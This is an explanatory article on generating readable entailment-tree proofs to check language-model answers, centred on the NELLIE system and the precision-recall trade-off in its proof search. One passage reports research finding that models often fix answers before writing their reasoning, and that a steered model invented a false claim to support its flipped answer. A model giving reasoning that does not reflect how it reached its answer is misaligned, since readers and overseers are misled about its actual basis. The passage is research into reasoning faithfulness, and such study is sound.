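# Generating Readable Proofs to Check Language-Model Answers, and the Trade-off Between Precision and Recall

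## Proof trees, and what precision and recall mean for them

In question answering, proof generation is a way of checking a candidate answer by searching for an explicit argument for it. The argument is a tree of short statements that ends in facts already accepted. A language model usually proposes the statements, and a separate model or program accepts or rejects each step. A person can then read the tree and see what the answer rests on. The search can fail to find a proof of a right answer, which lowers recall, the share of right answers that get a proof. It can also find a convincing proof of a wrong answer, which lowers precision, the share of proofs that are of right answers. Many design changes that raise precision lower recall, and vice versa.

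Suppose a school science test asks what a mirror does to the beam of a flashlight, and one option is "reflects it". Joining the question and the option in one declarative sentence gives the hypothesis, the claim to prove. A proof tree for it might look like this:

```
A mirror reflects light from a flashlight.
├── A mirror reflects the light that hits it.
│   ├── A reflective object reflects the light that hits it.
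│   └── A mirror is a kind of reflective object.
└── A flashlight gives off light.
```

The hypothesis is the root of the tree. The three sentences with nothing beneath them are its leaves, and each needs support from the question text or from a fixed collection of accepted sentences called the fact corpus. A proof is grounded if all its leaves have that support. The remaining sentence, about mirrors and the light that hits them, is an intermediate conclusion that the search generated. A step, or decomposition, consists of a parent statement and the two or three premises beneath it, which together are meant to be sufficient to prove it. This tree has two steps. The step checker is the model or program that judges each step separately.

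*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first dataset of such trees. The lower step above is adapted from it. EntailmentBank holds 1,840 trees, with 5,881 steps, for multiple-choice questions from US school science exams. Three trained annotators wrote the trees, and a second person reviewed the steps. The work took about 20 minutes a question. Half the trees have one or two steps, and the rest have 3 to 17. The steps are small because the annotators tried to include everything a young child would need.

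Most of the leaves come from WorldTree, a corpus of explanations for the same kind of exam question. The original version, presented in *WorldTree* (2018), has handmade explanations for about 1,680 questions from third to fifth grade. The second version has about 9,000 facts in 82 tables, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021). Each table covers one kind of relation, such as what causes what, so its facts tend to share a sentence pattern like "X is a kind of Y". A WorldTree explanation is a set of about six facts linked by shared words, and EntailmentBank added the structure that shows which of these facts imply which.

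### Entailment and backward chaining

The upper step of the mirror tree is not logically valid, because its premises don't establish that the flashlight's beam reaches a mirror. But it meets the looser standard that EntailmentBank's annotators used, textual entailment, under which a conclusion is acceptable if "a person would typically infer" it from the premises.

*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) defines entailment for a competition between programs that try to recognise it. A text entails a hypothesis when someone with ordinary language skills and background knowledge can infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. Annotators were to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain, and to assume common knowledge, such as that a country's capital lies in that country. They still had to reject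 hypotheses fairly often. For example, a report that Italy's parliament may let the exiled royal family return does not entail that the family returns. The organisers dropped 19.2% of the text-hypothesis pairs from the test set because annotators disagreed about them. A step checker trained on judgements of this kind therefore learns a standard that people apply differently.

In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), Korman, Mack and colleagues described how formal logic fails to capture textual entailment. "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France", but the inference requires knowing that Paris is in France, which is not a fact of logic. Logic also permits inferences that no reader would draw, because anything follows from a contradiction. Korman and colleagues also reject high probability as the test. Someone who enters a raffle with a million tickets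 will almost certainly lose, but the entry does not entail the loss. They say instead that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis outright.

Korman and colleagues also show that textual entailment is not transitive. In a long mathematical proof, every line may follow obviously from the one before, but no ordinary reader could jump from the axioms to the theorem. A proof tree addresses this by writing out the lines in between, but doubt still accumulates over the steps. If each of three steps had a 90% chance of leading from true premises to a true conclusion, and the chances were independent, the whole tree would have a 73% chance. Textual entailment is also not monotonic, which means that extra information can undo an inference. Korman and colleagues illustrate this with sarcasm, but in school science exceptions are a more common cause.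 For example, the rule that birds fly supports the conclusion that a particular bird flies, until someone adds that the bird is a penguin.

Someone or something has to find the tree, and the usual method is backward chaining. The search starts from the claim, splits it into premises that would establish it, and looks those up. If it cannot find a premise, it splits that premise in turn. Weir and Van Durme (2022), in *Dynamic Generation of Interpretable Inference Rules in a Neuro-Symbolic Expert System*, give the example of a small disease classifier that has to prove Contagious(flu). It holds two facts, Contagious(influenza) and OtherName(flu, influenza), and one rule:

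Contagious(X) ⇐ OtherName(X, Y) ∧ Contagious(Y)

In words, X is contagious if X has another name, Y, and Y is contagious. No stored fact matches Contagious(flu), so the search matches it to the left side of the rule, which sets X to "flu". The search must then prove OtherName(flu, Y) and Contagious(Y). The first matches the stored fact about names, which sets Y to "influenza". The second then becomes Contagious(influenza), which is also a stored fact, so the proof is complete.

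In the expert systems of earlier decades, engineers wrote every such rule by hand. Weir and Van Durme's system, NELLIE, has a language model write its decompositions on demand, in English. Chaining can also run forward, from the facts to everything that follows from them. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) did this with small sets of English facts and rules, deriving every conclusion it could and then looking for the question among them. With 9,000 facts, most of those conclusions would be irrelevant to the question, which is a good reason to start from the claim.

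### Counting proofs

Precision and recall are standard measures for any system that retrieves or detects things. For proofs, with at most one proof counted per answer option, they are:

- proof recall = right answers with an accepted proof ÷ all right answers
- proof precision = right answers with an accepted proof ÷ all options, right or wrong, with an accepted proof

An accepted proof of a wrong option is a false proof, and in Weir and Van Durme's scoring it counts against precision even if the system doesn't choose that option. The invented results below cover ten questions with four options each. The system picks the option with the highest-scoring proof.

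| Question | Right answer proved? | Wrong options proved (of 3) | Highest-scoring proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | right answer | correct |
| 2 | yes | 0 | right answer | correct |
| 3 | yes | 1 | right answer | correct |
| 4 | yes | 0 | right answer | correct |
| 5 | yes | 2 | wrong option | incorrect |
| 6 | yes | 1 | right answer | correct |
| 7 | yes | 0 | right answer | correct |
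| 8 | no | 1 | wrong option | incorrect |
| 9 | no | 1 | wrong option | incorrect |
| 10 | no | 0 | none | no answer |
| Total | 7 of 10 | 6 of 30 | | 6 correct |

Recall is 7/10, or 70%. Precision is 7/13, or 54%, which looks poor for a system that proved 70% of the right answers and only 20% of the wrong options. The cause is the number of wrong options. There are three for every right answer, so a small rate of false proofs gets three chances per question to do damage. If the system proves a share *r* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong options, then

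precision = *r* / (*r* + 3*f*)

With *r* at 70%, precision reaches 90% only when *f* falls to about 2.6%, or roughly one wrong option in 39. A system that proved right and wrong options equally often would have a precision of 25%, the same as guessing.

The formula also shows the trade-off. If a more lenient step checker accepted proofs of 9 right answers and 12 wrong options, recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 43%. A stricter one that accepted proofs of 4 right answers and 1 wrong option would have 80% precision and 40% recall.

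Accuracy is the share of questions the system gets right, 60% in the table, and differs from both precision and recall. The false proofs in questions 3 and 6 lowered precision but not accuracy, because the right answer's proof scored higher. In question 5, the system had a proof of the right answer, but a false proof scored higher, so it got the question wrong. The outscored rate is the share of questions on which this happens, here 10%.

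### Choosing an answer by proof, or auditing one

In the table the proofs select the answer, as they do in Weir and Van Durme's system. For a question about an unfavourable effect of ethanol as a fuel, the system turns the four options into four hypotheses, such as "Using ethanol as fuel decreases farm land available for food production", and searches for proofs of each. It chooses the option with the best proof, and gives no answer if it finds no proofs. The alternative is an audit, in which a language model answers by whatever means it has and a prover then looks for a proof of that answer.

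The proof causes the answer only under selection. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) proposes a test that separates the two cases by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If we remove from the corpus the fact that a mirror is a reflective object, a selecting system loses its proof about the flashlight. Unless it can find another proof, it will pick a different option or none. Under an audit, the same deletion changes the verdict on the answer but not the answer itself, because the model chose it before the search began. Even under selection, the proof explains only why one option beat the others, not why the language model proposed those premises or why the checker accepted them.

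*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that the reasoning a language model writes before answering may not be the cause of its answer, so writing it out is not necessarily a kind of selection. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested whether five small models fixed their answers in advance. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal state just before it began to reason. On an AUC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases on three tasks about facts, sports and social norms. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most. Pushing the internal state towards the opposite answer often flipped the result, and one model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to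 support its new answer. The effect depends on the task and the model, and the same intervention flipped few answers in a model built for extended reasoning.

When a system produces its answers and proofs separately, the two can differ considerably in quality. Tafjord and colleagues compared their program with an earlier one, PRover, that assembled its proofs after the fact. On questions that needed five steps of reasoning, PRover got 99.3% of the answers right, but only 65.1% of its proofs exactly matched a correct one.

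An audit can still catch errors, and high precision is easier to reach in an audit than in selection because an audit tests one claim per question instead of four. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the prover from the table audits it, accepting 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It will accept 56 right answers and 4 wrong ones, for a precision of 93%. The same prover's precision was 54% when it had to consider every option. The 93% is probably too high, because it assumes that the model's wrong answers are no easier to prove than the average wrong option on a test, and a capable model's mistakes are likely to be the plausible ones.

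### Readable, grounded, valid, true

A readable proof may still be bad. Four properties are easy to confuse: whether people can read the proof, whether its leaves have support (grounded), whether each step follows from its premises (valid), and whether the conclusion is true. The penguin and robin examples below come from Weir and Van Durme; the other two are invented. The table assumes that the corpus contains the everyday facts.

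| Proof | Readable | Grounded | Valid | True conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds; birds can fly; so penguins can fly. | yes | yes | no | no |
| A robin is a dax; all daxes are birds; so a robin is a bird. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Some mammals live in the sea; whales live in the sea; so whales are mammals. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A formal proof of a theorem, ten thousand lines long | hardly | yes | yes | yes |

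The penguin proof fails because "birds can fly" is a generalisation with exceptions. A corpus can reasonably include it, but the proof step applies it to penguins, which are one of the exceptions. Grounding alone therefore does not prevent false conclusions. True leaves and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion under strict deduction, but only make one likely under textual entailment.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, treat grounding and validity as independent criteria and show how a single false sentence can violate either. The statement that Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the source text gives 1955, and invalid if earlier steps established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. They also cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8%. Plain-language trees have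 similar errors. Dalvi and colleagues examined 50 flawed trees from their own model and found that about a fifth had the right leaves but invalid steps. In one, the premises that one person was in a dark room and another was looking into it led to the conclusion that the second person could see the first.

A true conclusion can also be the wrong answer. One of NELLIE's hypotheses was that an embryo inherits half its chromosomes from its mother, which is true, but the question called for an explanation of something else, and the rewriting had lost that context. Even a flawless proof of this hypothesis would count as a false proof, so some of a system's lost precision comes from the step that writes the hypothesis. Recall, by contrast, can credit bad proofs, because it counts any accepted proof of a right answer, including one as bad as the whale proof. Weir and Van Durme caution that higher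 recall may only reflect more incorrect proofs of true statements.

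## How NELLIE searches a fact corpus for a proof of each candidate answer

NELLIE is an expert system in which a language model writes the rules. Weir and Van Durme introduced it in September 2022. Peter Clark joined them for the revised paper, *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022), last revised in August 2024. The settings below are from the 2024 version, except in a few comparisons with earlier versions.

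NELLIE works much like a classical expert system, except that some conditions in its rules call neural networks. It runs on Prolog, a programming language with backward chaining built in, and its facts are the roughly 9,000 sentences of WorldTree. In the flu example, ordinary Prolog would look up OtherName(flu, Y) among its stored facts. With a neural condition, it could instead pass "flu" to a trained model and use whatever names the model outputs as values of Y. NELLIE does this with whole English sentences. Prolog controls the order of the search, while the networks supply the facts and premises and check each step.

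### From option to hypothesis

The first network, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 text-to-text model, combines the question and each option into one sentence, the hypothesis. The search then tries to prove the hypothesis, not the option itself. For the ethanol question, which asked for an unfavourable effect, one option was "decreased cost of fuel production". The hypothesis printed for it is that using ethanol "has an unfavorable effect on the cost of fuel". This omits "decreased" and suggests that ethanol makes fuel more expensive, so a proof of it would not show whether the option is correct.

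An earlier version used GPT-J, a smaller general-purpose model prompted with worked examples. Weir and colleagues found that accuracy was more than 10 points lower with GPT-J, partly because it tended to generate true statements even for wrong options, as in the embryo example.

### Three rules for proving a sentence

NELLIE then tries to prove each hypothesis *h* with three general rules, which Weir and colleagues call meta-rules. A plus sign marks an input to a network and a minus sign marks an output.

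```
Match a fact
  PROVE(h) ⇐ RETRIEVE(h+, f−) ∧ ENTAILS(f, h)

Generate two premises
  PROVE(h) ⇐ RULEGEN(h+, f1−, f2−) ∧ ENTAILS([f1, f2], h)
             ∧ PROVE(f1) ∧ PROVE(f2)

Retrieve one premise and generate the other
  PROVE(h) ⇐ RETRIEVE(h+, f1−) ∧ RULEGEN(h+, f1+, f2−)
             ∧ ENTAILS([f1, f2], h) ∧ PROVE(f2)
```

The fact-matching rule proves *h* by retrieving a fact *f* from the corpus and checking that *f* entails *h*. The two-premise rule has the language model write a pair of premises, checks that together they entail *h*, and then tries to prove each one. The retrieved-premise rule takes one premise, *f1*, from the corpus and has the model write only the other, *f2*. It has no PROVE(*f1*) condition because facts in the corpus need no proof.

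PROVE also appears on the right-hand side of the rules, so NELLIE can build the tree by applying them to their own output. The rules contain no scientific knowledge. Two premises per step are enough because NELLIE can split a three-premise step into two steps with two premises each. In the first, *h* follows from *f1* and an intermediate sentence, and in the second, that sentence follows from *f2* and *f3*.

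The practice of generating rules during a search comes from Braid, a reasoner built at the company Elemental Cognition. In *Braid*, Kalyanpur, Breloff and colleagues (2020) wanted to fix two weaknesses of logical reasoning systems: people had to write the rules by hand, and terms had to match exactly. In their test case, the system must explain why Zoey, a character in a children's story, puts her plant near a sunny window. The story doesn't include the facts that plants need light and that Zoey wants hers to be healthy, so a system can't answer without rules that supply them. Braid produces such rules in two ways. It uses a language model trained on causal rules that crowdworkers wrote about short stories, and it adapts rules that worked before, such as changing "a child who has a toy wants it to work" to "Zoey, who has a plant, wants it to be healthy".

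Braid translates the story, the question and the generated rules into formal logic. The story's "put" and the question's "place" become different symbols, so Braid needs an approximate match, which it scores at 0.9, to connect them. NELLIE skips the translation and reasons over English sentences. This removes one source of error but makes matching harder, because a sentence can have many paraphrases and the corpus holds only one or two of them.

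### Matching a sentence to a fact

Matching two expressions is called unification in logic programming. In ordinary Prolog it is all or nothing: Contagious(flu) and Contagious(influenza) don't match. Weak unification, an idea from fuzzy logic, lets different symbols match to a degree. Weber, Minervini and colleagues (2019), in *NLProlog*, applied it to text. Their system represents phrases as vectors, and the degree of match between two phrases *s1* and *s2* is

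similarity(*s1*, *s2*) = ½ (1 + cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The result runs from 0 to 1, and "is located in" should score high against "lies in". With such matches, NLProlog can combine "Socrates was born in Athens" and "Athens belongs to Greece" to answer that Socrates was born in Greece. It learns the rule that links them from training data, given only the rule's general shape.

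Cosine similarity is symmetric, which is a drawback when testing whether one sentence proves another. "Birds have feathers" supports "robins have feathers" much better than the reverse, but both directions get the same score. NELLIE therefore uses an entailment model's confidence that the fact entails the sentence to prove.

Running that model on all 9,000 facts for every sentence would be slow, so NELLIE retrieves a few candidates first. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and an index finds the facts whose vectors are closest to the hypothesis's vector. Weir and colleagues trained the encoder to place hypotheses near the facts that support them, including facts that support only half of a hypothesis, so the same encoder can serve both the fact-matching rule and the retrieved-premise rule. Without this training, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points.

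The entailment model then takes the sentence and each candidate fact together as input. Weir and colleagues trained it on SciTail, a set of entailment examples drawn from science questions and web sentences, after an off-the-shelf model accepted too many bad matches. The accepted matches still vary in quality. In proofs printed as correct examples for an earlier version, the fact that recycling reduces the resources needed to make something supports "recycling conserves resources", which seems fine. But the support for "pond water is a kind of water" is "a pond is a kind of body of water", which describes ponds rather than the water in them.

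Some premises describe the situation in a particular question, such as someone rubbing two sticks together, so no general corpus will contain them. NELLIE therefore treats the question text, except its last sentence, as an extra fact that retrieval always returns. For example, one question begins by describing a snowshoe hare whose fur is brown in summer and white in winter, and a proof can use this information even if the corpus has no facts about snowshoe hares.

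### Steering the generator towards the corpus

If no fact matches, NELLIE splits the sentence into two premises, using a T5 model with 3 billion parameters trained to write pairs of premises for a given conclusion. Most claims have many valid decompositions, but only a few lead to sentences in the corpus, so a model sampling freely will mostly produce reasonable premises that the corpus doesn't support. NELLIE therefore samples only 40 of its 120 candidate pairs freely and steers the generation of the other 80.

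| Source of candidates | Fixed beforehand | What the model writes | Premises left to prove | Candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sampling | nothing | both premises | 2 | 40 |
| Template conditioning | pattern of the first premise | both premises | 2 | 40 |
| Retrieval conditioning | the whole first premise | the second premise | 1 | 40 |

Retrieval conditioning relies on the fact that language models write one word or word fragment at a time, each based on the text before it. NELLIE retrieves the 10 facts closest to the hypothesis and forces the generator to begin its output with one of them, as though the model had written it. The model then writes a second premise to go with the first. NELLIE does this four times for each fact. One of the two premises in every resulting step is therefore already grounded in the corpus.

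One proof from an earlier version shows the effect. The wording here is simplified, and the labels mark corpus facts.

```
Friction between two sticks makes them hotter.
├── Friction makes an object hotter. [fact]
└── Friction is the force between two sticks.
    ├── Friction arises when the surfaces of two objects rub together. [fact]
    └── Sticks are objects.
        └── A stick is a kind of object. [fact]
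```

At each of the two splits, one premise comes straight from the corpus, and the generated premise connects it to the sticks. The connection can be strained. "Friction is the force between two sticks" is an odd sentence, but something like it must hold for a general fact about friction to yield a conclusion about these sticks. Having to make a retrieved fact relevant is a plausible source of bad premises, and in the 2022 ablation, conditioning on retrieved facts raised recall and lowered precision.

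Template conditioning fixes only the form of the first premise. WorldTree's tables give its facts recurring sentence patterns, and Weir and colleagues listed about 150 of them by hand, including:

- ___ is a kind of ___
- ___ causes ___
- ___ is used for ___
- if ___ then ___
- as ___ increases ___ will ___

They kept the 50 patterns that fit at least 10 sentences in EntailmentBank's training trees. More than 85% of the intermediate conclusions in EntailmentBank also follow a table's pattern, so the patterns suit the middle of a tree as well as its leaves.

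Weir and colleagues taught the generator to follow a pattern by blanking out random parts of the first premise in its training examples. The model learned to restore the missing words and add the second premise. During a search, NELLIE gives the generator a hypothesis followed by a pattern, as in training. For the claim that plants use light to produce carbohydrates via photosynthesis, the pattern "___ causes ___" could give "chlorophyll causes plants to absorb light", a premise in the paper's illustration of the search. The pattern makes it more likely that the corpus has a sentence like this premise, but the premise still needs a proof, unlike a retrieved fact.

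An earlier form of the algorithm tried all 50 patterns at every step. With the 2024 settings, NELLIE instead finds the 10 past questions most similar to the current hypothesis, takes the patterns used in their annotated explanations, and divides the 40 candidates evenly among those patterns. For example, a question about inherited traits might get patterns for inheritance and kinds of animals, but not one for electrical conductivity.

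Variety among candidates matters for all three sources. NELLIE uses nucleus sampling, which draws each next word at random from the smallest set of words whose combined probability reaches 95%. Lowering that threshold below 80% reduced accuracy by 10–15%, presumably because the candidates became too alike. An earlier configuration aimed for 650 candidates a step, and removing duplicates left about 400. Weir and colleagues report that a smaller T5 model allowed far more candidates per hypothesis, but a much lower proportion were good, and accuracy was more than 5 points lower than with the 3-billion-parameter model.

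### Checking each step

NELLIE keeps a pair of premises only if it passes every one of a series of filters. The 3-billion-parameter model that generates the premises also serves as the first entailment filter. The second is a separate classifier trained on EntailmentBank and eQASC, a crowdsourced collection of two-premise inferences in which bad examples outnumber good ones by nearly three to one. Each entailment filter rejects any step to which it gives less than a 70% chance of being an entailment.

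Requiring both filters to accept a step favours precision over recall. Suppose each filter accepted 90% of good steps and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes were independent. Together they would accept 81% of the good steps and only 4% of the bad ones. NELLIE's filters probably do less well than this, because one of them shares its weights with the generator and so may accept bad steps that the generator tends to produce.

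NELLIE also uses two other kinds of filter. Simple text rules remove candidates with unwanted wording, and a "self-ask" filter has a language model judge whether each generated premise is true. An entailment filter doesn't check truth, so it should accept the earlier proof about the robin and the daxes, because the conclusion follows from the premises. The self-ask filter should remove that proof, which saves NELLIE the time it would spend looking for facts about daxes. A premise that passes the self-ask filter still needs support from the corpus or the question, no matter how confident the model is that it is true.

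The 70% threshold is the setting that most directly controls NELLIE's balance between precision and recall. NELLIE's designers tuned it along with several other settings in about 300 trials, and the threshold and the sampling range mattered most. They described the threshold's effect as "too low = too many bad proofs, too high = no proofs". They chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on a development set. Accuracy doesn't count a false proof if another proof outscores it, so a system meant for auditing answers would probably need a stricter threshold.

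### The weakest step, and when the search stops

Once a tree is complete, NELLIE scores it by its weakest step. If *h* splits into *p1* and *p2*, the score is

score(*h*) = min( score(*p1*), score(*p2*), confidence that *p1* and *p2* entail *h* )

A sentence matched to a single fact gets the confidence of that match as its score. Using a corpus fact directly as a premise doesn't lower the score.

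Weber and colleagues allow either the minimum or the product of the scores, while Kalyanpur and colleagues choose the proof whose confidences have the largest product. The choice affects long proofs most. Under the minimum, a proof with five steps at 0.85 each scores higher than a proof with one step at 0.80. Under the product, the five-step proof scores only 0.44. The five-step proof is riskier if the confidences are treated as independent probabilities. But a product would push NELLIE towards short proofs with big leaps, and a neural classifier's confidences are not reliable probabilities anyway. The drawback of the minimum is that it ignores how doubt accumulates across steps, so a long tree of mediocre steps scores the same as a single mediocre step.

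For each sentence, the search goes through the same stages:

1. Look for facts that entail the sentence. If there are any, return them and stop.
2. Otherwise, generate candidate decompositions and filter them.
3. Check whether any surviving pair can be grounded immediately, with both premises either taken from the corpus or matched to a fact. If so, return those proofs and stop.
4. Otherwise, take the surviving pairs one at a time and start again from stage 1 with each unproved premise.

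Checking every pair before going deeper saves time, since lookups take little compute and can run in batches, while each deeper level requires more text from the generator. But the search doesn't always find the best proof, because if a sentence has a barely acceptable match in the corpus, NELLIE uses it and never looks for a stronger proof with two premises.

The weakest-step rule makes pruning simple. If stage 4 has found a proof that scores 0.85, and the next pair of premises entails the sentence with a confidence of 0.80, NELLIE skips that pair because no proof that uses it can score above 0.80. Weber and colleagues pruned in the same way, raising the minimum acceptable score each time they found a proof, and reported that this was crucial to making their search practical. Their pruning never loses the best proof within the permitted depth, provided that proof clears the initial threshold.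 NELLIE lacks this guarantee because it samples its decompositions and may never generate the right one.

Even with pruning, the search can't be exhaustive. Before filtering, 120 candidates leave 200 premises to prove, one for each of the 40 with a retrieved fact and two for each of the other 80. If all of those premises needed splitting too, the next level would have 40,000. NELLIE stops at a depth of 5 and searches for at most 180 seconds per option, or 12 minutes for a four-option question if it takes the options one at a time. In the 2022 version, the limits were a depth of 4 and 90 seconds, and a call to the generator took a couple of seconds. Weir and Van Durme noticed that the search in that version rarely went beyond the first one or two decompositions of the hypothesis, because most of the time went to exploring the deeper levels below them.

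A missing proof is therefore weak evidence against an answer. It may mean that the claim is false, that the corpus lacks a needed fact, that the generator didn't produce the right premise, or that the search ran out of time. NELLIE picks the option whose best proof scores highest, without distinguishing between these causes.

This comparison is needed because a proof can support an answer without showing that it is better than the others. One question asks which rock is most useful for studying the history of living organisms, and the answer is limestone. The proof in Weir and colleagues' illustration is that limestone is a sedimentary rock, that sedimentary rocks contain fossils, and that fossils can be used to study the history of organisms. This shows that limestone is useful, but not that it is *more* useful than basalt, granite or marble. NELLIE gets the answer right only if it finds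 no equally good proof for the other three rocks.

### One question from start to finish

A question in the paper's appendix asks how forest fires affect the lithosphere, the rigid outer layer of the Earth. The options are (A) increasing soil erosion, (B) causing air pollution, (C) increasing seismic activity and (D) causing violent dust storms. NELLIE chose (A), with this proof:

```
Forest fires can affect the lithosphere by increasing soil erosion.
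├── Forest fires increase soil erosion. [fact]
└── Soil erosion can affect the lithosphere.
    ├── Soil erosion is when wind and moving water move soil from fields.
    │   └── [fact in nearly the same words]
    └── As soil changes, the lithosphere will change.
        ├── As one part of something changes, the rest of it will change.
        │   └── If a component of something changes, the whole thing will change. [fact]
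        └── Soil is a part of the lithosphere.
            └── [fact in the same words]
```

We can reconstruct how the search reached this proof from the published algorithm. NELLIE first looked for a single fact that entails the hypothesis and found none, which is unsurprising because the hypothesis joins two claims. It then generated and filtered candidate decompositions. In the pair used in the proof, one premise is itself a corpus fact, that forest fires increase soil erosion, with no other sentence beneath it. Retrieval conditioning probably produced this pair, because a premise that the model writes itself normally appears above the fact that supports it.

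That left one premise to prove, that soil erosion can affect the lithosphere. NELLIE found no single fact that supported it and no pair of premises that both matched facts, since either would have ended the search with a shorter proof. So it split the premise into a definition of soil erosion and the claim that the lithosphere changes as soil changes. The definition matched a fact. The other claim has the form "as ___ will ___", one of the WorldTree patterns, so it may have come from template conditioning, although free sampling could also have produced it. NELLIE split this claim once more, and both resulting premises matched facts. The finished tree is three decompositions deep, within the limit of five.

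The proof's score is the lowest of six confidences, one for each of the three decompositions and one for each of the three matches. The appendix doesn't give the values. If the decompositions had scored 0.91, 0.83 and 0.90, and the matches 0.95, 0.88 and 0.99, the proof's score would be 0.83, whereas multiplying the six confidences would give 0.56.

The proof is easy to read and its conclusion is right, but one of its matches is doubtful. The corpus fact is that changing a component changes the whole, while the generated premise is that changing one part changes *the rest*. These claims are different, since repainting a door changes the house but not its windows. The original fact and the fact that soil is part of the lithosphere would have given the conclusion directly and more soundly. The step above also needs the unstated assumption that moving soil counts as changing it, but NELLIE's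 filters accepted both steps.

The lower part of the tree would also support a wrong answer. Dust storms move soil, and soil is part of the lithosphere, so dust storms can affect the lithosphere. To complete a proof of (D), NELLIE would need only the premise that forest fires cause violent dust storms. The corpus may not contain this premise, but a loose match to a fact about fires, wind or bare soil would be enough. If the weakest step in the false proof scored 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the proof above, NELLIE would answer (D).

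## What retrieval and templates each did to NELLIE's proofs in 2022

In the first version of the NELLIE paper, from September 2022, Weir and colleagues ran an ablation, removing two methods one at a time to find out what each contributes. Both methods steer NELLIE's generator towards its corpus. Retrieval conditioning fixes the first premise of a step, while template conditioning fixes only its sentence pattern. The researchers reported the precision and recall of the proofs as well as accuracy, so we can work out how each method affected proofs of right and wrong answers.

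The main test used 339 EntailmentBank questions. EntailmentBank's task is to rebuild the tree for an answer known to be right, so its test set has no wrong options. Weir and colleagues took the wrong options from the original school exam questions. Of the 339 questions, 109 are fully groundable, meaning the corpus holds all the facts a proof needs. The other 230 may or may not have a grounded proof.

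A second test used 1,664 WorldTree questions, which also aren't guaranteed to have a fully grounded proof. Weir and colleagues compare this task to a course exam where the teacher hands out a very large study guide and expects students to combine its facts themselves. In both tests, NELLIE had 90 seconds to search for proofs of each option, or six minutes for a four-option question.

The results on EntailmentBank were:

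| Version of NELLIE | Proof precision | Proof recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.5% | 52.1% |
| Without template conditioning | 37.1% | 57.4% |
| Without retrieval conditioning | 55.3% | 35.3% |

Retrieval raised recall by 16.8 points and lowered precision by 11.8, while templates raised precision by 6.4 points and lowered recall by 5.3.

NELLIE's accuracy is its proof recall minus the outscored rate, the share of questions on which a false proof scores higher than a true one. For the full system, this was 52.1% − 8.3% = 43.8%. NELLIE proved the right answer on about 177 questions, but a false proof scored higher on about 28 of them, so it got 149 right. Of the 190 questions it failed on, 162 had no proof of the right answer, nearly six times as many as had a true proof that was outscored.

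Retrieval is useful in a system that must choose an option, even though it makes the average proof less trustworthy. Accuracy can never exceed recall, so without retrieval it could be at most 35.3%. Retrieval therefore added at least 8.5 points to accuracy.

### How often a wrong option got a proof

Precision depends on both true and false proofs, so it doesn't show directly how many wrong options NELLIE proved. But the earlier formula, precision = *r* / (*r* + 3*f*), can be rearranged to give *f*, the share of wrong options with a proof:

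*f* = *r* × (1 − precision) / (3 × precision)

For the full system, this is 0.521 × 0.565 / (3 × 0.435), or about 0.23. The table below gives the same calculation for all three versions. Its figures are derived from the published precision and recall, not measured in the paper.

| Version of NELLIE | Right answers proved (of 339) | Wrong options proved (of 1,017) | Share of wrong options proved |
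|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 177 | 229 | 23% |
| Without template conditioning | 195 | 330 | 32% |
| Without retrieval conditioning | 120 | 97 | 10% |

The calculation assumes that every question has four options and that precision counts at most one proof per option. If either assumption is wrong, the shares in the last column will be wrong too. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because such an error would probably affect all three similarly.

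Retrieval multiplied the number of true proofs by about 1.5 and the number of false proofs by about 2.4. Templates cut false proofs by about 30% and true proofs by only 9%.

With retrieval added, NELLIE proved a net 57 more right answers and 132 more wrong options. Only 30% of the additional proofs were of right answers, compared with the 25% expected from picking options at random. With templates added, it proved a net 18 fewer right answers and 101 fewer wrong options. Only 15% of the lost proofs were of right answers, so losing them improved NELLIE's precision.

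Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the test set is small and NELLIE samples its premises at random. The effect of retrieval on recall is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if removing retrieval had changed the result for all 339 right answers, with gains and losses equally likely, the typical net change would be about 18 answers, and the actual change was 57. The same reasoning suggests that templates reduced false proofs, because the typical net change among 1,017 wrong options would be at most about 32, and the actual change was 101. This calculation treats the options as independent, which is not quite true. It is less certain that templates caused the loss of 18 true proofs. The loss would be convincing if templates had changed the result for only 50 right answers, but not if they had changed it for 200.

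### Why retrieval brings in false proofs

Retrieval conditioning leaves only one premise of each step needing support, instead of two. This makes proofs easier to complete, but it also removes one of the two checks a bad decomposition would otherwise have to pass.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generated premise has a 30% chance of finding support in the corpus if it was written for a right answer, and a 15% chance if it was written for a wrong one. If two such premises both need support, and their chances are independent, a right answer has a 9% chance of being proved and a wrong one about 2%, so the right answer is four times as likely to be proved. If only one premise needs support, as with retrieval, the chances are 30% and 15%, and the right answer is only twice as likely to be proved. Retrieval therefore increases both kinds of proof, but the false ones by a larger factor.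 The derived rates follow this pattern. NELLIE was 3.7 times as likely to prove a right answer as a wrong option without retrieval, and 2.3 times as likely with it.

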